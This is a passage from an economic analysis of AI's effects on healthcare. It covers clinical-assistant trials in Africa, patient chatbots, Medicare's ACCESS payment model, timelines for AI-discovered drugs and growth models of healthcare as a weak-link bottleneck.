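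The raw failure rate was slightly lower for the officers without AI, but the two groups worked in different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23 percent of the AI patients and only 9 percent of the others. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, with a margin of error from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The assistant might prevent 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one. A big benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is quite possible. Few treatments failed in either group, so there was little room for improvement.

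The officers also disregarded a lot of advice. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts judged 92 percent safe and appropriate, but officers followed the advice fully in 20 percent of cases and partly in 57 percent. The experts thought the officer's response was justified only 28 percent of the time. In the earlier study, Penda had coached its staff and shown them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 percent, half the rate among officers without the tool. The trial added no such incentives. Penda's model, GPT-4o, is also far behind those of late 2026, but a better model would help only if officers acted on its advice.

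Records also improved in the trial, so the weak effect on patients looks puzzling. A study at two Nigerian clinics, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), suggests an explanation. Health workers wrote a plan for each patient and revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor then examined the same patient and compared the two plans without knowing which was which.

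The workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients and said the feedback helped. Academic doctors who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The workers accepted about a third of the model's suggestions and were barely better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. So an AI-assisted note can make care look better than it was, even where nobody is paid more for the note.

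The assistant in Nairobi cost $0.04 per patient in model use, while spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15. That saving more than covers the model use, but the comparison excludes the cost of building and maintaining the system. The assistant did not save labour, since the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without it.

### Patients who ask a chatbot

Patients can also ask an AI chatbot whether a rash needs attention instead of going to a clinic, which requires no billing code, prior authorization or hospital's consent. In a 2024 KFF poll, about one in six American adults said they used AI chatbots for health information at least once a month. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people worldwide were asking ChatGPT about health every day.

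It is much less clear whether these people then visit the doctor less. The usage figures don't show whether they do, and nobody has run a randomized trial large enough to settle whether giving patients chatbots reduces their visits. Evidence on telehealth, an older substitute for the clinic, is discouraging. Ashwood, Mehrotra and colleagues (2017), in *Direct-To-Consumer Telehealth May Increase Access To Care But Does Not Decrease Spending*, studied patients in California who could phone or video-call a doctor about coughs and similar illnesses. Only 12 percent of the calls replaced a visit elsewhere. The rest were new use, and spending rose.

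A chatbot is different because the insurer pays nothing for the extra questions. Suppose 100 people ask one about a cough, and its answers lead 12 of them to cancel a visit. If all visits cost the same, medical spending falls as long as fewer than 12 others see a doctor only because of the chatbot's advice. Some of those added visits would be for pneumonia and should happen even though they add to spending.

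The saving also depends on people using the advice well. Bean and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) ran an experiment with about 1,300 people in Britain. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of test cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35 percent, no better than people using their usual methods. The people using the models often left out important details or misread the answers. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones are probably better at asking questions.

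### Paying for lower blood pressure

The American government has started to change what it pays for. When CMS (2025) announced a ten-year experiment, ACCESS, it wrote that payment had "not kept pace with technology-enabled care". Under ACCESS, which began on July 5, 2026, Medicare pays participating organisations to manage a chronic condition, whether they use doctors, nurses, an app or AI.

The 70-year-old woman with diabetes and high blood pressure could sign up with one of them. CMS sets the payment for her group of conditions at $420 in the first year and $210 in later years. Medicare owes 80 percent of that, or $28 a month in the first year, and she owes the other $7. Medicare holds back half of its share until the year ends, according to ArentFox Schiff's *CMS ACCESS Model Update*. To collect the full amount, the organisation must get at least half of its patients to meet every target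 for their condition, as Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model* explains. One target is lowering blood pressure by 10 points.

At $150 an hour, $420 a year buys less than three hours of a doctor's time, so a company that relies mainly on doctors will struggle. A company whose software handles most of the contact with patients might do well, and the first participants include start-ups that sell AI doctors. ACCESS removes one obstacle, the lack of a fee when no doctor sees the patient, but it doesn't change the licensing laws on who may prescribe.

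It also doesn't guarantee savings. The $420 comes on top of the woman's usual care, and Medicare saves only if she then needs fewer visits or admissions. Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS office in charge of the experiment, acknowledged in September that new technology in healthcare has often meant "new costs layered on top of old ones" (Payerchin, 2026, *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume*). CMS can reduce a payment when a patient also gets overlapping services elsewhere, which should help.

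A company paid for improvement could earn part of its fee from changes its treatment didn't cause. People tend to enrol when their blood pressure is unusually high, and many of those readings would fall without any treatment. The company could also recruit patients who seem likely to improve. CMS would need a good comparison group to measure how much the treatment itself helped.

There are no results yet on health or spending, and the first patients will complete their first year in July 2027 at the earliest. CMS had accepted 160 organisations by September, and private insurers covering 165 million people have pledged to adopt similar payments. According to *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026), CMS will add heart failure, chronic lung disease, addiction and smoking in spring 2027. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports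 that CMS also wants to extend the experiment to primary care.

Earlier payment reforms have saved money, but not much. *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that 2025 was the best year yet for accountable care organisations. A separate programme, ACO REACH, saved $988 million in 2024 and ends this year, according to *Soon-to-expire ACO REACH generates more savings for Medicare* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026).

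Full capitation would give providers a stronger reason to use AI to cut costs, but it would also reward them for making patients look sicker. Suppose Medicare pays a private plan $12,000 a year for an average member, and a newly recorded diagnosis raises a member's risk score from 1.0 to 1.2. The plan then collects $14,400, even if it treats her the same as before. In January 2026, Kaiser affiliates agreed to pay $556 million to settle federal allegations that they had pressed doctors to add diagnoses to charts after visits. ACCESS gives providers less reason to make patients look sicker, because it pays only $60 a year more for advanced heart, kidney and metabolic conditions than for early ones.

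### American obstacles and medical ones

The high cost of handling a bill is the most clearly American obstacle. Germany and the Netherlands also have many insurers but process bills for a fraction of the cost, so Congress or the insurers could remove much of this expense without waiting for better AI. Fee-for-service is the reason a practice loses income when a message replaces a visit, and Kaiser's experience in Hawaii suggests that visits can fall quickly once that penalty is gone. Coding is harder to classify as American, because any payer that pays more for sicker patients creates a reason to record more illness.

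Reorganizing a hospital around new software seems to be hard everywhere. Britain failed at it even though it doesn't have American billing, and the VHA ran into trouble replacing a system its staff already knew. Scribes produced only modest savings at Kaiser, and clinical officers in Nairobi passed over good advice, which also suggests that changing the payment system would not be enough. Better AI may overcome some of these obstacles, particularly if it can finish a task without someone having to read and act on its suggestions.

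Where there are no doctors, nobody loses fees to the software, so few people have a reason to block it. That should make adoption easier in much of Africa, as it already does for chatbots. But the Kenyan and Nigerian studies tested AI alongside trained health workers, and neither compared this with no care at all, which is the alternative for many of the patients who might benefit most.

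## How quickly could treatments discovered with AI reach patients?

New medicines can lower health spending by keeping people out of hospital, as some heart drugs have done. Billing is less of an obstacle for drugs than for software, because doctors generally adopt a drug that clearly works. The main delay comes earlier, when companies test the drug in people.

### From target to approval

Most drugs act on a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. Researchers choose a target, look for a molecule that affects it and try the best candidates in cells and animals. The company then runs three phases of human trials and asks the FDA for approval. The whole process can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

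The trial lengths and the first two pass rates below are FDA figures cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The Phase 3 pass rate comes from Ruxandra Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026).

| Stage | What happens | Usual length | Share that go on | What AI has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | Researchers choose a target, find a molecule and try it in cells and animals | Several years | | Much faster search for molecules |
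| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people take the drug, to check safety and dose | Several months | 70% | More drugs seem to pass |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients take it, to see whether it seems to work | Several months to 2 years | 33% | No clear change |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients take it or a comparison treatment | 1 to 4 years | 58% | Faster paperwork |
| FDA review | The agency examines the results | 6 to 10 months after it accepts the application | Most | Faster paperwork |

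The FDA's figure for Phase 3 is only 25 to 30 percent. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of about 13 percent with Teslo's figure and 6 percent with the FDA's. Teslo puts the overall rate at about 10 percent, so the true rate is probably between 6 and 13 percent.

Most of the money goes on the later trials. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) quotes Bijan Salehizadeh, a healthcare investor, who calls the costs of Phases 2 and 3 "massive". In osteoporosis, Phase 3 alone costs between $500 million and $1 billion, according to Teslo.

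### What faster discovery would save

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the drug company Takeda, took about four years to discover and should take about seven more to reach an FDA decision. Work on it began around 2016, according to IntuitionLabs. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, identified the compound in 2020, and the FDA should decide on it in early 2027.

Scientific Computing World reports that AI has cut early discovery from years to months. If it had cut zasocitinib's four years to six months, the total would have been

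0.5 + 7 = 7.5 years instead of 11

or 32 percent less. For a drug that takes the full 15 years, the same saving would be 23 percent. And if AI had found the compound on the first day, patients would still have waited seven years.

AI can also speed up trial paperwork. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders told investors its models can cut the time to write trial reports "from months to minutes". Saving three months after each phase would take another nine months off the total. But Salehizadeh fears that AI will speed up only tasks like these and leave the hardest operational work, such as enrolling patients at hundreds of sites, largely unchanged.

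### Why failures matter more than speed

If we ignore the few drugs that the FDA rejects, we can use the pass rates in the table to work out how many trials the industry has to run for every ten drugs that succeed.

| | Phase 1 trials | Phase 2 trials | Phase 3 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 75 | 52 | 17 |
| AI finds molecules twice as fast | 75 | 52 | 17 |
| Every drug passes Phase 1 | 52 | 52 | 17 |
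| AI doubles the share that pass Phase 2 | 37 | 26 | 17 |

Faster discovery doesn't change the numbers in the table, because it supplies more candidates without making any of them more likely to work. Doubling the Phase 2 pass rate halves the number of early trials needed, so the same patients and money could produce more drugs. In *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), Shaywitz describes a paper he wrote with Andreas Bender and others that reached the same conclusion with a fuller model. It compared equal improvements in speed, cost and success at each stage, and found that higher success in trials helped most, especially around Phase 2.

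Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* shows that the number of drugs in development has doubled while American approvals have stayed at around 50 a year. Formation Bio runs clinical trials as its business, so it has an interest in calling them the bottleneck, but the counts come from the FDA and an industry database.

So far AI seems to help with designing molecules, when the greater need is for better targets. Bilodeau reports that AI-discovered drugs have done better than others in Phase 1 but may lose that advantage in later trials. This would be expected if the software is good at designing safe molecules that act predictably in the body but is no better than people at choosing targets. Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro, argues that this is the case. According to Shaywitz, she compares the industry to a locksmith who keeps getting better at making keys for the wrong locks.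 In 2024, 37 targets each had more than 50 drugs in development, and together they accounted for about a quarter of all drug-target pairings in development.

Koller expects AI to transform medicine eventually. She attributes the slow start to a lack of the fast, cheap and accurate feedback that lets AI improve quickly. A programmer finds out within seconds whether code runs, but a drug developer may wait years to learn whether a patient benefited. Stronger evidence that a drug's target causes the disease would raise the drug's odds of success, but getting that evidence requires measuring far more human biology than anyone has so far.

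### The leading drugs in late 2026

No AI-designed drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026. According to AIAIAI.FYI, these three are the furthest along:

| Drug and disease | Stage | Results so far | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | FDA review | Clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks in 69–71% of patients, against 11–13% on placebo | FDA decision in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib, lung scarring | Phase 3, about 320 patients in China | Phase 2a, 71 patients: lung capacity up 98.4 mL on the top dose, down 20.3 mL on placebo | Main results around October 2029 |
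| GB-0895, severe asthma | Two Phase 3 trials, 786 patients each | None yet from Phase 3 | Main results in late 2028 or early 2029 |

Zasocitinib has the best results of the drugs credited to AI, though the case for calling it an AI drug is the weakest. Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and chose a target that other researchers had already validated. The company's head of research declines to call it the first AI-approved drug.

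Rentosertib is a better test of what AI can do, since generative AI proposed both the target and the molecule. If it works, AI will have found a valid target as well as a molecule that acts on it. But a 12-week trial in 71 patients is very little evidence for a disease that lasts years. The Phase 3 trial, which lasts a year for each patient, should establish whether the drug works.

Other candidates have done worse. Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get past an early trial. In September 2024 the AI drug company Recursion reported that its drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain was safe but showed little sign of working, according to Fortune (2025). About two-thirds of all drugs that enter Phase 2 fail there, so we can learn little about AI from a few failures or from one approval.

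### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is much more optimistic. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines "powerful AI", meaning millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each able to plan experiments and direct people or robots to carry them out. He thinks it could produce the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

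Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries made roughly once a year. These are usually new ways to measure or alter living things, such as gene editing with CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several of them, so he thinks talent matters more than luck or money. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria, for example, for 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes. Most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, which means many teams could pursue them at once. He concludes that vastly more talent could speed them up at least tenfold.

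There is a little evidence for this part of the argument. Mion (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* that Anthropic's Claude discovered a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes. If it does, it would be the kind of discovery Amodei has in mind, but only one, far fewer than ten a year.

He doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, data are often poor, and living systems are hard to predict. Laws and habits also slow progress. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing laboratory tests that replace slower experiments on animals.

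He argues that trials are slow mostly because most drugs barely work. It takes a huge study to prove that a cancer drug adds a few months of life. When a drug works very well, regulators move faster, as they did with the COVID vaccines, which he says took nine months to approve. He thinks his timetable is feasible if each drug takes about a year, many drugs are in trials at once, and each disease takes a few attempts.

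How quickly treatments reach patients depends mostly on how long each one takes to test. If testing takes a year, researchers can try five times in five years and learn from each failure, but if it takes seven years, as it did for zasocitinib, they get only one attempt.

### Does a better drug need a shorter trial?

Teslo replies that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her best example is osteoporosis, for which researchers have an unusually good animal model, a rat without ovaries. Drugs that work in the rat usually work in women, so 83.7 percent of Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis drugs succeed. Yet those trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because researchers have to wait for enough participants to break a bone. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

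This shows that being confident in a drug does not shorten its trial. But Amodei's argument is about drugs with large effects, which is a different matter. A standard rule of thumb for the size of a trial is

patients per group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the average share of patients who have the event, such as a fracture, and d is the difference between the two groups. Suppose 10 percent of women on the existing treatment break a bone within three years. If a new drug cuts that to 8 percent, the trial needs about 3,300 women per group. If it cuts it to 2 percent, 140 are enough. Or the company could enrol the 3,300 anyway and, if the drug worked immediately, have its answer within a few months.

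So a drug that works dramatically needs a smaller or shorter trial to prove that it works. But zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, suggests that this isn't enough to get a drug to patients quickly. With success rates of about 70 and 12 percent, by the same rule, a trial would need only a dozen patients per group, and the effect was visible in 16 weeks. It still took seven years to get from the compound to the FDA's decision. Presumably much of that time was spent finding the dose, checking the safety of a pill that people may take for decades, and organising the next trial. The COVID vaccines went faster partly because governments treated them as an emergency, which they don't do for psoriasis drugs.

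Teslo also points out that AI needs data from human trials to predict what will work in people. In an interview with Pablo Lubroth, the drug researcher Jack Scannell notes that the roughly 90 percent of projects that fail in humans presumably worked well in mice and cells. AI trained mainly on data from mice and cells may therefore also pick drugs that fail in people. Amodei would answer that AI can invent better laboratory models. He could be right, but someone would first have to check those models against human results.

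In *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), the economist Tyler Cowen accepted much of Amodei's essay but thought institutions and laws would slow progress more than Amodei expects.

In a video for investors in Anthropic's share offering in November 2026, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. According to Constantin, Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called this impossible for cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness. The prediction is bolder than the one in Amodei's earlier essay, whose 5 to 10 years began with the arrival of powerful AI rather than now, and he was selling shares when he made the new one. At zasocitinib's pace, a cure approved by late 2036 would have to exist as a compound by late 2029.

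### Waiting for the disease, and waiting for permission

Some of those seven years can't be cut. A trial can show that a drug slows Alzheimer's only as fast as untreated patients get worse, and as Shaywitz remarks, computing power can't speed that up. Ageing is the extreme case, since a trial of whether a drug lengthens life could last decades.

Regulations cause other delays. Before a first human trial in the United States, a company typically needs clearance from the FDA and an ethics board. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator. Teslo says trials start about twice as fast there, based on informal interviews with industry leaders. She wants the United States to copy the system, partly because more early trials would produce more human data for AI.

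The FDA has relaxed several requirements. In April 2025 it announced a plan to replace many animal tests with computer models and tests on human cells, starting with antibody drugs. That June it created vouchers meant to cut its review of drugs it considers national priorities from 10–12 months to one or two. In early 2026 its leaders said that one large trial, backed by other evidence, would normally be enough for approval, instead of the two trials the agency had traditionally expected.

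For a typical drug, these changes would save months rather than years. The voucher can save at most about a year. Dropping the second trial saves a lot of money but often little time, because companies tend to run both trials at the same time, as Generate Biomedicines is doing with GB-0895. Replacing animal tests should help most with drugs whose effects in people are poorly predicted by those tests, provided the new tests predict them better.

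Regulators could save more time by accepting surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. Bone scans can show an effect within months or a couple of years, while showing it in fractures would take many more patients and years. Whether a trial has to wait for fractures then depends on the evidence for the surrogate and on regulators' rules. Investors also respond when regulators accept surrogates. Teslo cites a 2015 study in which blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research money than solid tumours. The FDA accepts surrogates in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours.

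But a drug that improves a surrogate measure, such as bone density, may not prevent fractures. To find out, researchers need trials that track both, and they often have to gather the data from rival companies. Qualifying bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials took 12 years. Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow, opaque approval process. AI could help with the analysis, but a company that pays for the work gains little because its competitors can use the validated measure too.

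## How much can one slow sector hold back a whole economy?

Even if AI makes American healthcare cheaper, the saving will add little to total output. The greater concern for a growth forecast is that AI could transform most of the economy but leave hospitals as they are.

### The direct gain

Sahni, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending*, produced the estimate of 5 to 10 percent that Baily and Kane cite. They considered specific uses of the AI that existed at the time. They calculated that wider adoption could save $200 billion to $360 billion a year, in 2019 dollars, within five years and without harming quality or access. With health spending at 18 percent of GDP, the saving is worth between

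0.05 × 18% = 0.9% and 0.10 × 18% = 1.8% of GDP

Total output rises by that much only if the people and equipment that healthcare no longer needs produce something else. A fee cut alone would not raise output. Spread over five years, this one-time gain would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth, which would then return to its old rate. Even the high estimate of the total gain is less than the American economy usually grows in a year.

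More recent assessments cast doubt on whether there will be any saving. Kocher, Zhao and Duffy, in *Thinking About the Impact of AI on U.S. Health Care Costs*, expect AI under fee-for-service to raise total spending, at least in the short to medium term. According to Owens (2026), in *AI's rocky road in health care*, the Peterson Health Technology Institute thinks AI will probably make the sector "even more expensive and wasteful" unless government and industry intervene. Clinical advice from AI could also raise spending. In a study of 200 cases described by Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. Doctors don't have to follow such recommendations, and some of the extra tests might catch a disease, but the result makes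 savings look less likely.

### Why a slow sector gets more expensive

Suppose a nurse and a factory worker both earn $30 an hour. New machines double the number of products the factory worker makes in an hour, and over the years his wage rises to $60, so the wage cost of each product stays the same. The nurse still looks after as many patients as before, but the hospital has to pay her close to $60 or lose her to the factory. The wage cost of each patient therefore almost doubles, although nothing in the hospital has got worse. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, or cost disease.

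How much healthcare can hold back the whole economy depends on how readily people replace it with other things when its price rises. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 0.5 and healthcare becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to everything else, people buy about 5 percent less of it relative to everything else. The price rises by more than the quantity falls, so healthcare takes a larger share of spending. With an elasticity of 1 its share stays constant, and above 1 it shrinks.

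Coey (2025) illustrates the extreme case, an elasticity of zero, with an economy that makes only houses and computer code, which people always want in equal amounts. Say it has 100 workers, each of whom can produce one house or one unit of code. At first, 50 build houses and 50 write code. If coders become nine times as productive, the economy needs only 10 of them, the other 90 build houses, and output rises from 50 of each to 90. If coders become 99 times as productive, output rises to 99 of each. It can never pass 100, because 100 workers can build only 100 houses even if none of them write code.

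Houses are a weak link in this economy because nothing can replace them and they limit the total. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of development on the same idea. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure was enough to destroy the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, however well the other parts worked.

### Tenfold growth everywhere except in healthcare

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, complain that people who invoke bottlenecks often fail to say how much faster growth the bottlenecks would still allow. A small model gives a rough answer for healthcare. Let H stand for the output of healthcare and X for the output of everything else, both set to 1 today. If the elasticity between them is 0.5, total output is

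Y = 1 ÷ (0.82/X + 0.18/H)

Suppose that over ten years AI raises X tenfold and does nothing for healthcare:

Y = 1 ÷ (0.082 + 0.18) ≈ 3.8

Total output then grows by about 14 percent a year, compared with 26 percent if healthcare had kept up. That is a large slowdown, but 14 percent is still transformative. At the usual 2 percent a year, the same total growth would take 68 years. Healthcare's share of spending rises from 18 percent to about 69 percent (0.18 ÷ 0.262).

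The ten-year average hides a sharp slowdown. Output grows by 20 percent in the first year and by only 8 percent in the tenth, when less than a third of spending goes to the things that are still growing quickly. If X grows another tenfold in the following decade, total output grows by only about 3 percent a year. Even with unlimited amounts of everything else, output can't exceed

1 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 5.6

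times its starting level. So stagnant healthcare would not prevent an explosive decade, but it would prevent a second one.

In this model the rest of the economy still makes ten times as much as before. A chip factory doesn't need hospital beds to make chips. Total output rises less than tenfold because people who already have ten times as much of everything else value another hospital bed far more than even more of those things. Stagnant hospitals therefore limit how much the value of total output grows, but the model gives no reason to think they would slow other industries.

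The assumption that healthcare doesn't improve for a decade is also pessimistic. If AI made healthcare 10 percent more productive, total output would end up at 4.1 instead of 3.8, almost 7 percent higher. The same improvement would add less than 2 percent to output today, because a modest gain in a slow sector is worth more when everything else has become abundant. If healthcare output doubled over the ten years, the economy would grow by 19 percent a year.

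Some parts of healthcare might also keep pace with the rest of the economy. Axios puts administration at about a quarter of health spending. If AI sped up that quarter as much as everything else and only the other three quarters stood still, output would grow 4.5-fold, or about 16 percent a year.

A forecaster should worry more that other sectors will turn out like healthcare. Schools, courts and building sites have their own licences, regulations and habits, and much of their work is physical or personal. If half the economy stands still while the other half grows tenfold,

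Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/10 + 0.5) ≈ 1.8

Growth is then about 6 percent a year, and output can never do more than double.

### When workers can move

The calculation so far assumes that workers don't change sectors. Healthcare would then become an absurd 100 times as expensive relative to other things. Wages in hospitals would presumably soar, and people would leave other jobs to work there, especially if AI were doing much of their old work.

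Suppose instead that labour is the only input, workers move freely, and each worker outside healthcare produces A times as much as before. The best division of workers gives

Y = 1 ÷ (0.82/√A + 0.18)²

With A at 10, total output grows 5.2-fold, or 18 percent a year. Healthcare's share of workers rises from 18 to 41 percent, so the sector produces 2.3 times as much care even though each worker is no more productive. The ceiling on total output rises from 5.6 to about 31 times today's level.

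The real economy would fall somewhere in between. Training a care assistant takes weeks, but training a doctor takes about a decade. American workers are already moving into healthcare, which accounted for nearly two-thirds of the jobs the country added in the year to October 2026.

The table gives annual growth over the ten years for different elasticities. In every case the rest of the economy becomes ten times as productive.

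| | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare stands still, workers stay put | 8% | 14% | 19% |
| Healthcare stands still, workers move | 16% | 18% | 20% |
| Half the economy stands still, workers stay put | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| Half the economy stands still, workers move | 8% | 9% | 11% |

Over ten years, the elasticity matters a great deal if workers can't move between sectors, but little if they can, because the slow sector can then expand by hiring. In the table, growth falls to its usual rate only when half the economy stands still, the elasticity is low and workers can't move. If only healthcare stands still, growth stays above its usual rate in every case.

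### What infinite software would be worth

Weak links also limit how much a fast sector can contribute. Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he also notes that electric light, engines, antibiotics and the internet did not change the long-run growth rate of about 2 percent.

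Jones asks how much richer Americans would be if software were free and unlimited. If s is the share of GDP that goes to some input and σ is the elasticity, making that input infinitely productive multiplies total output by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is 1, so output is multiplied by 1 ÷ 0.98, a rise of about 2 percent.

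The same formula limits the direct gain from healthcare. If AI supplied unlimited free care, output would be multiplied by 1 ÷ 0.82, a rise of 22 percent. With an elasticity of 0.3, the rise would be only 9 percent. These figures measure gains in GDP, and people would surely value perfect healthcare far more highly.

In the published version of his essay, as Conversable Economist summarizes it, Jones supposes that AI replaces all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of all inputs. In that scenario, GDP rises by 19 percent. This matches an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, since 2^0.25 is about 1.19. With an elasticity of 0.5, GDP would double.

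These examples hold the rest of the economy fixed, so a programmer made redundant by free software never produces anything else. They also don't allow for unlimited cognitive labour inventing a better robot, which is most of what AI optimists expect it to do. They are a good argument against the idea that automating software alone would make the country rich, but they can't be used to predict what happens as AI spreads from one kind of work to the next.

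The elasticity is uncertain. One reason to think it is below 1 is that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent now. Computing power grew enormously over that time, but the price of computers fell faster than their use grew. Estimates of the elasticity between labour and capital are also mostly below 1. The mean in one large review is 0.3, and the estimate in a more recent study is about 0.4 to 0.5.

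But the elasticity may not be constant. *AI and Scale* (2026) models automation with a fixed cost for training an AI system, which large firms can spread over more work. Applied to computer vision, the model projects that 23 percent of firms, accounting for 60 percent of employment, will have automated by 2035. In the model, the elasticity between labour and AI starts above 1 and falls below 1 as automation spreads. If that is right, formulas that assume a fixed low elasticity understate the gains from early automation, when firms can still easily replace people with AI.

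### Seventy years of automation, measured by a chatbot

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses American data to estimate how much weak links restrain growth. It builds on a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which argued that bottlenecks could limit how much automation raises growth. That paper also found that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

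Jones and Tonetti model the economy as many tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them. Firms assign each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. When a firm switches a task from a person to a machine, the two cost about the same, so the switch itself gains almost nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and people hardly improve.

They therefore divide productivity growth, meaning the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain, into two parts. One is a baseline that includes people's own improvement. The other is machines' share of income multiplied by how much faster machines improve than people. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, the figures are

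−0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6% ≈ 1.2% a year

Nearly all of the growth came from using machines that got better. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the country would have lost at least 87 percent of that growth, because the machines would have kept improving at work that was no longer the bottleneck.

To calculate this, they needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. Nobody collects such data, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. The tool first listed tasks that had been essential to each sector throughout the period and that people could do in principle. It then estimated how far machines had automated each task in each decade. By its estimates, the average share of tasks automated in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining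 human tasks each year.

Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement", and their results depend heavily on it. When they halve the chatbot's estimate of the rate of automation, the advantage of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and most of their account of the past no longer holds. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to find out how much the answers vary, which will show whether the chatbot is consistent but not whether it is accurate.

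The estimated minimum advantage of machines also fell between drafts, from 5 points a year in the February abstract (in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I*, 2026) to 3 in the March version.

### Two futures for growth

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research, which produces more ideas. They run the simulation with two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

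| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth of income per person | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Level of income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite shortly before 2060 |

Income can't become infinite. The figure means that the model's growth rate rises without limit. In reality, something the model omits, such as energy or land, would stop that rise. The fast scenario also starts with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are only a rough guide.

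The two scenarios differ so much because of how strongly growth feeds on itself. Jones and Tonetti summarize this in a single number, which is approximately

(0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) ÷ 3%

Growth eventually explodes if the number is above 1. It is just below 1 in the slow scenario, where machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks a year, and about 2 in the fast one, where they take over about 4 percent a year. The 1.43 comes from the elasticity of 0.3 and would be larger if tasks could replace each other more easily.

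All of this assumes that machines can eventually do every task. If even 3 percent of tasks always need a person, growth in both scenarios eventually falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slow scenario, though, such tasks make no visible difference for the next 75 years.

In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones showed newer results. The slow scenario had hardly changed, but growth in the fast one now reached 13 percent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's response to another of his talks, gives 2040 as the year growth reaches that rate and reports that the newer draft uses an elasticity of 0.2. Jones is known for stressing bottlenecks, yet his fast scenario is close to the 14 percent that the simple two-sector model gives when only healthcare stands still. The two numbers rest on quite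 different assumptions, so the agreement is mostly coincidence. But either rate would be several times anything the United States has sustained.

### Would innovators attack the bottleneck?

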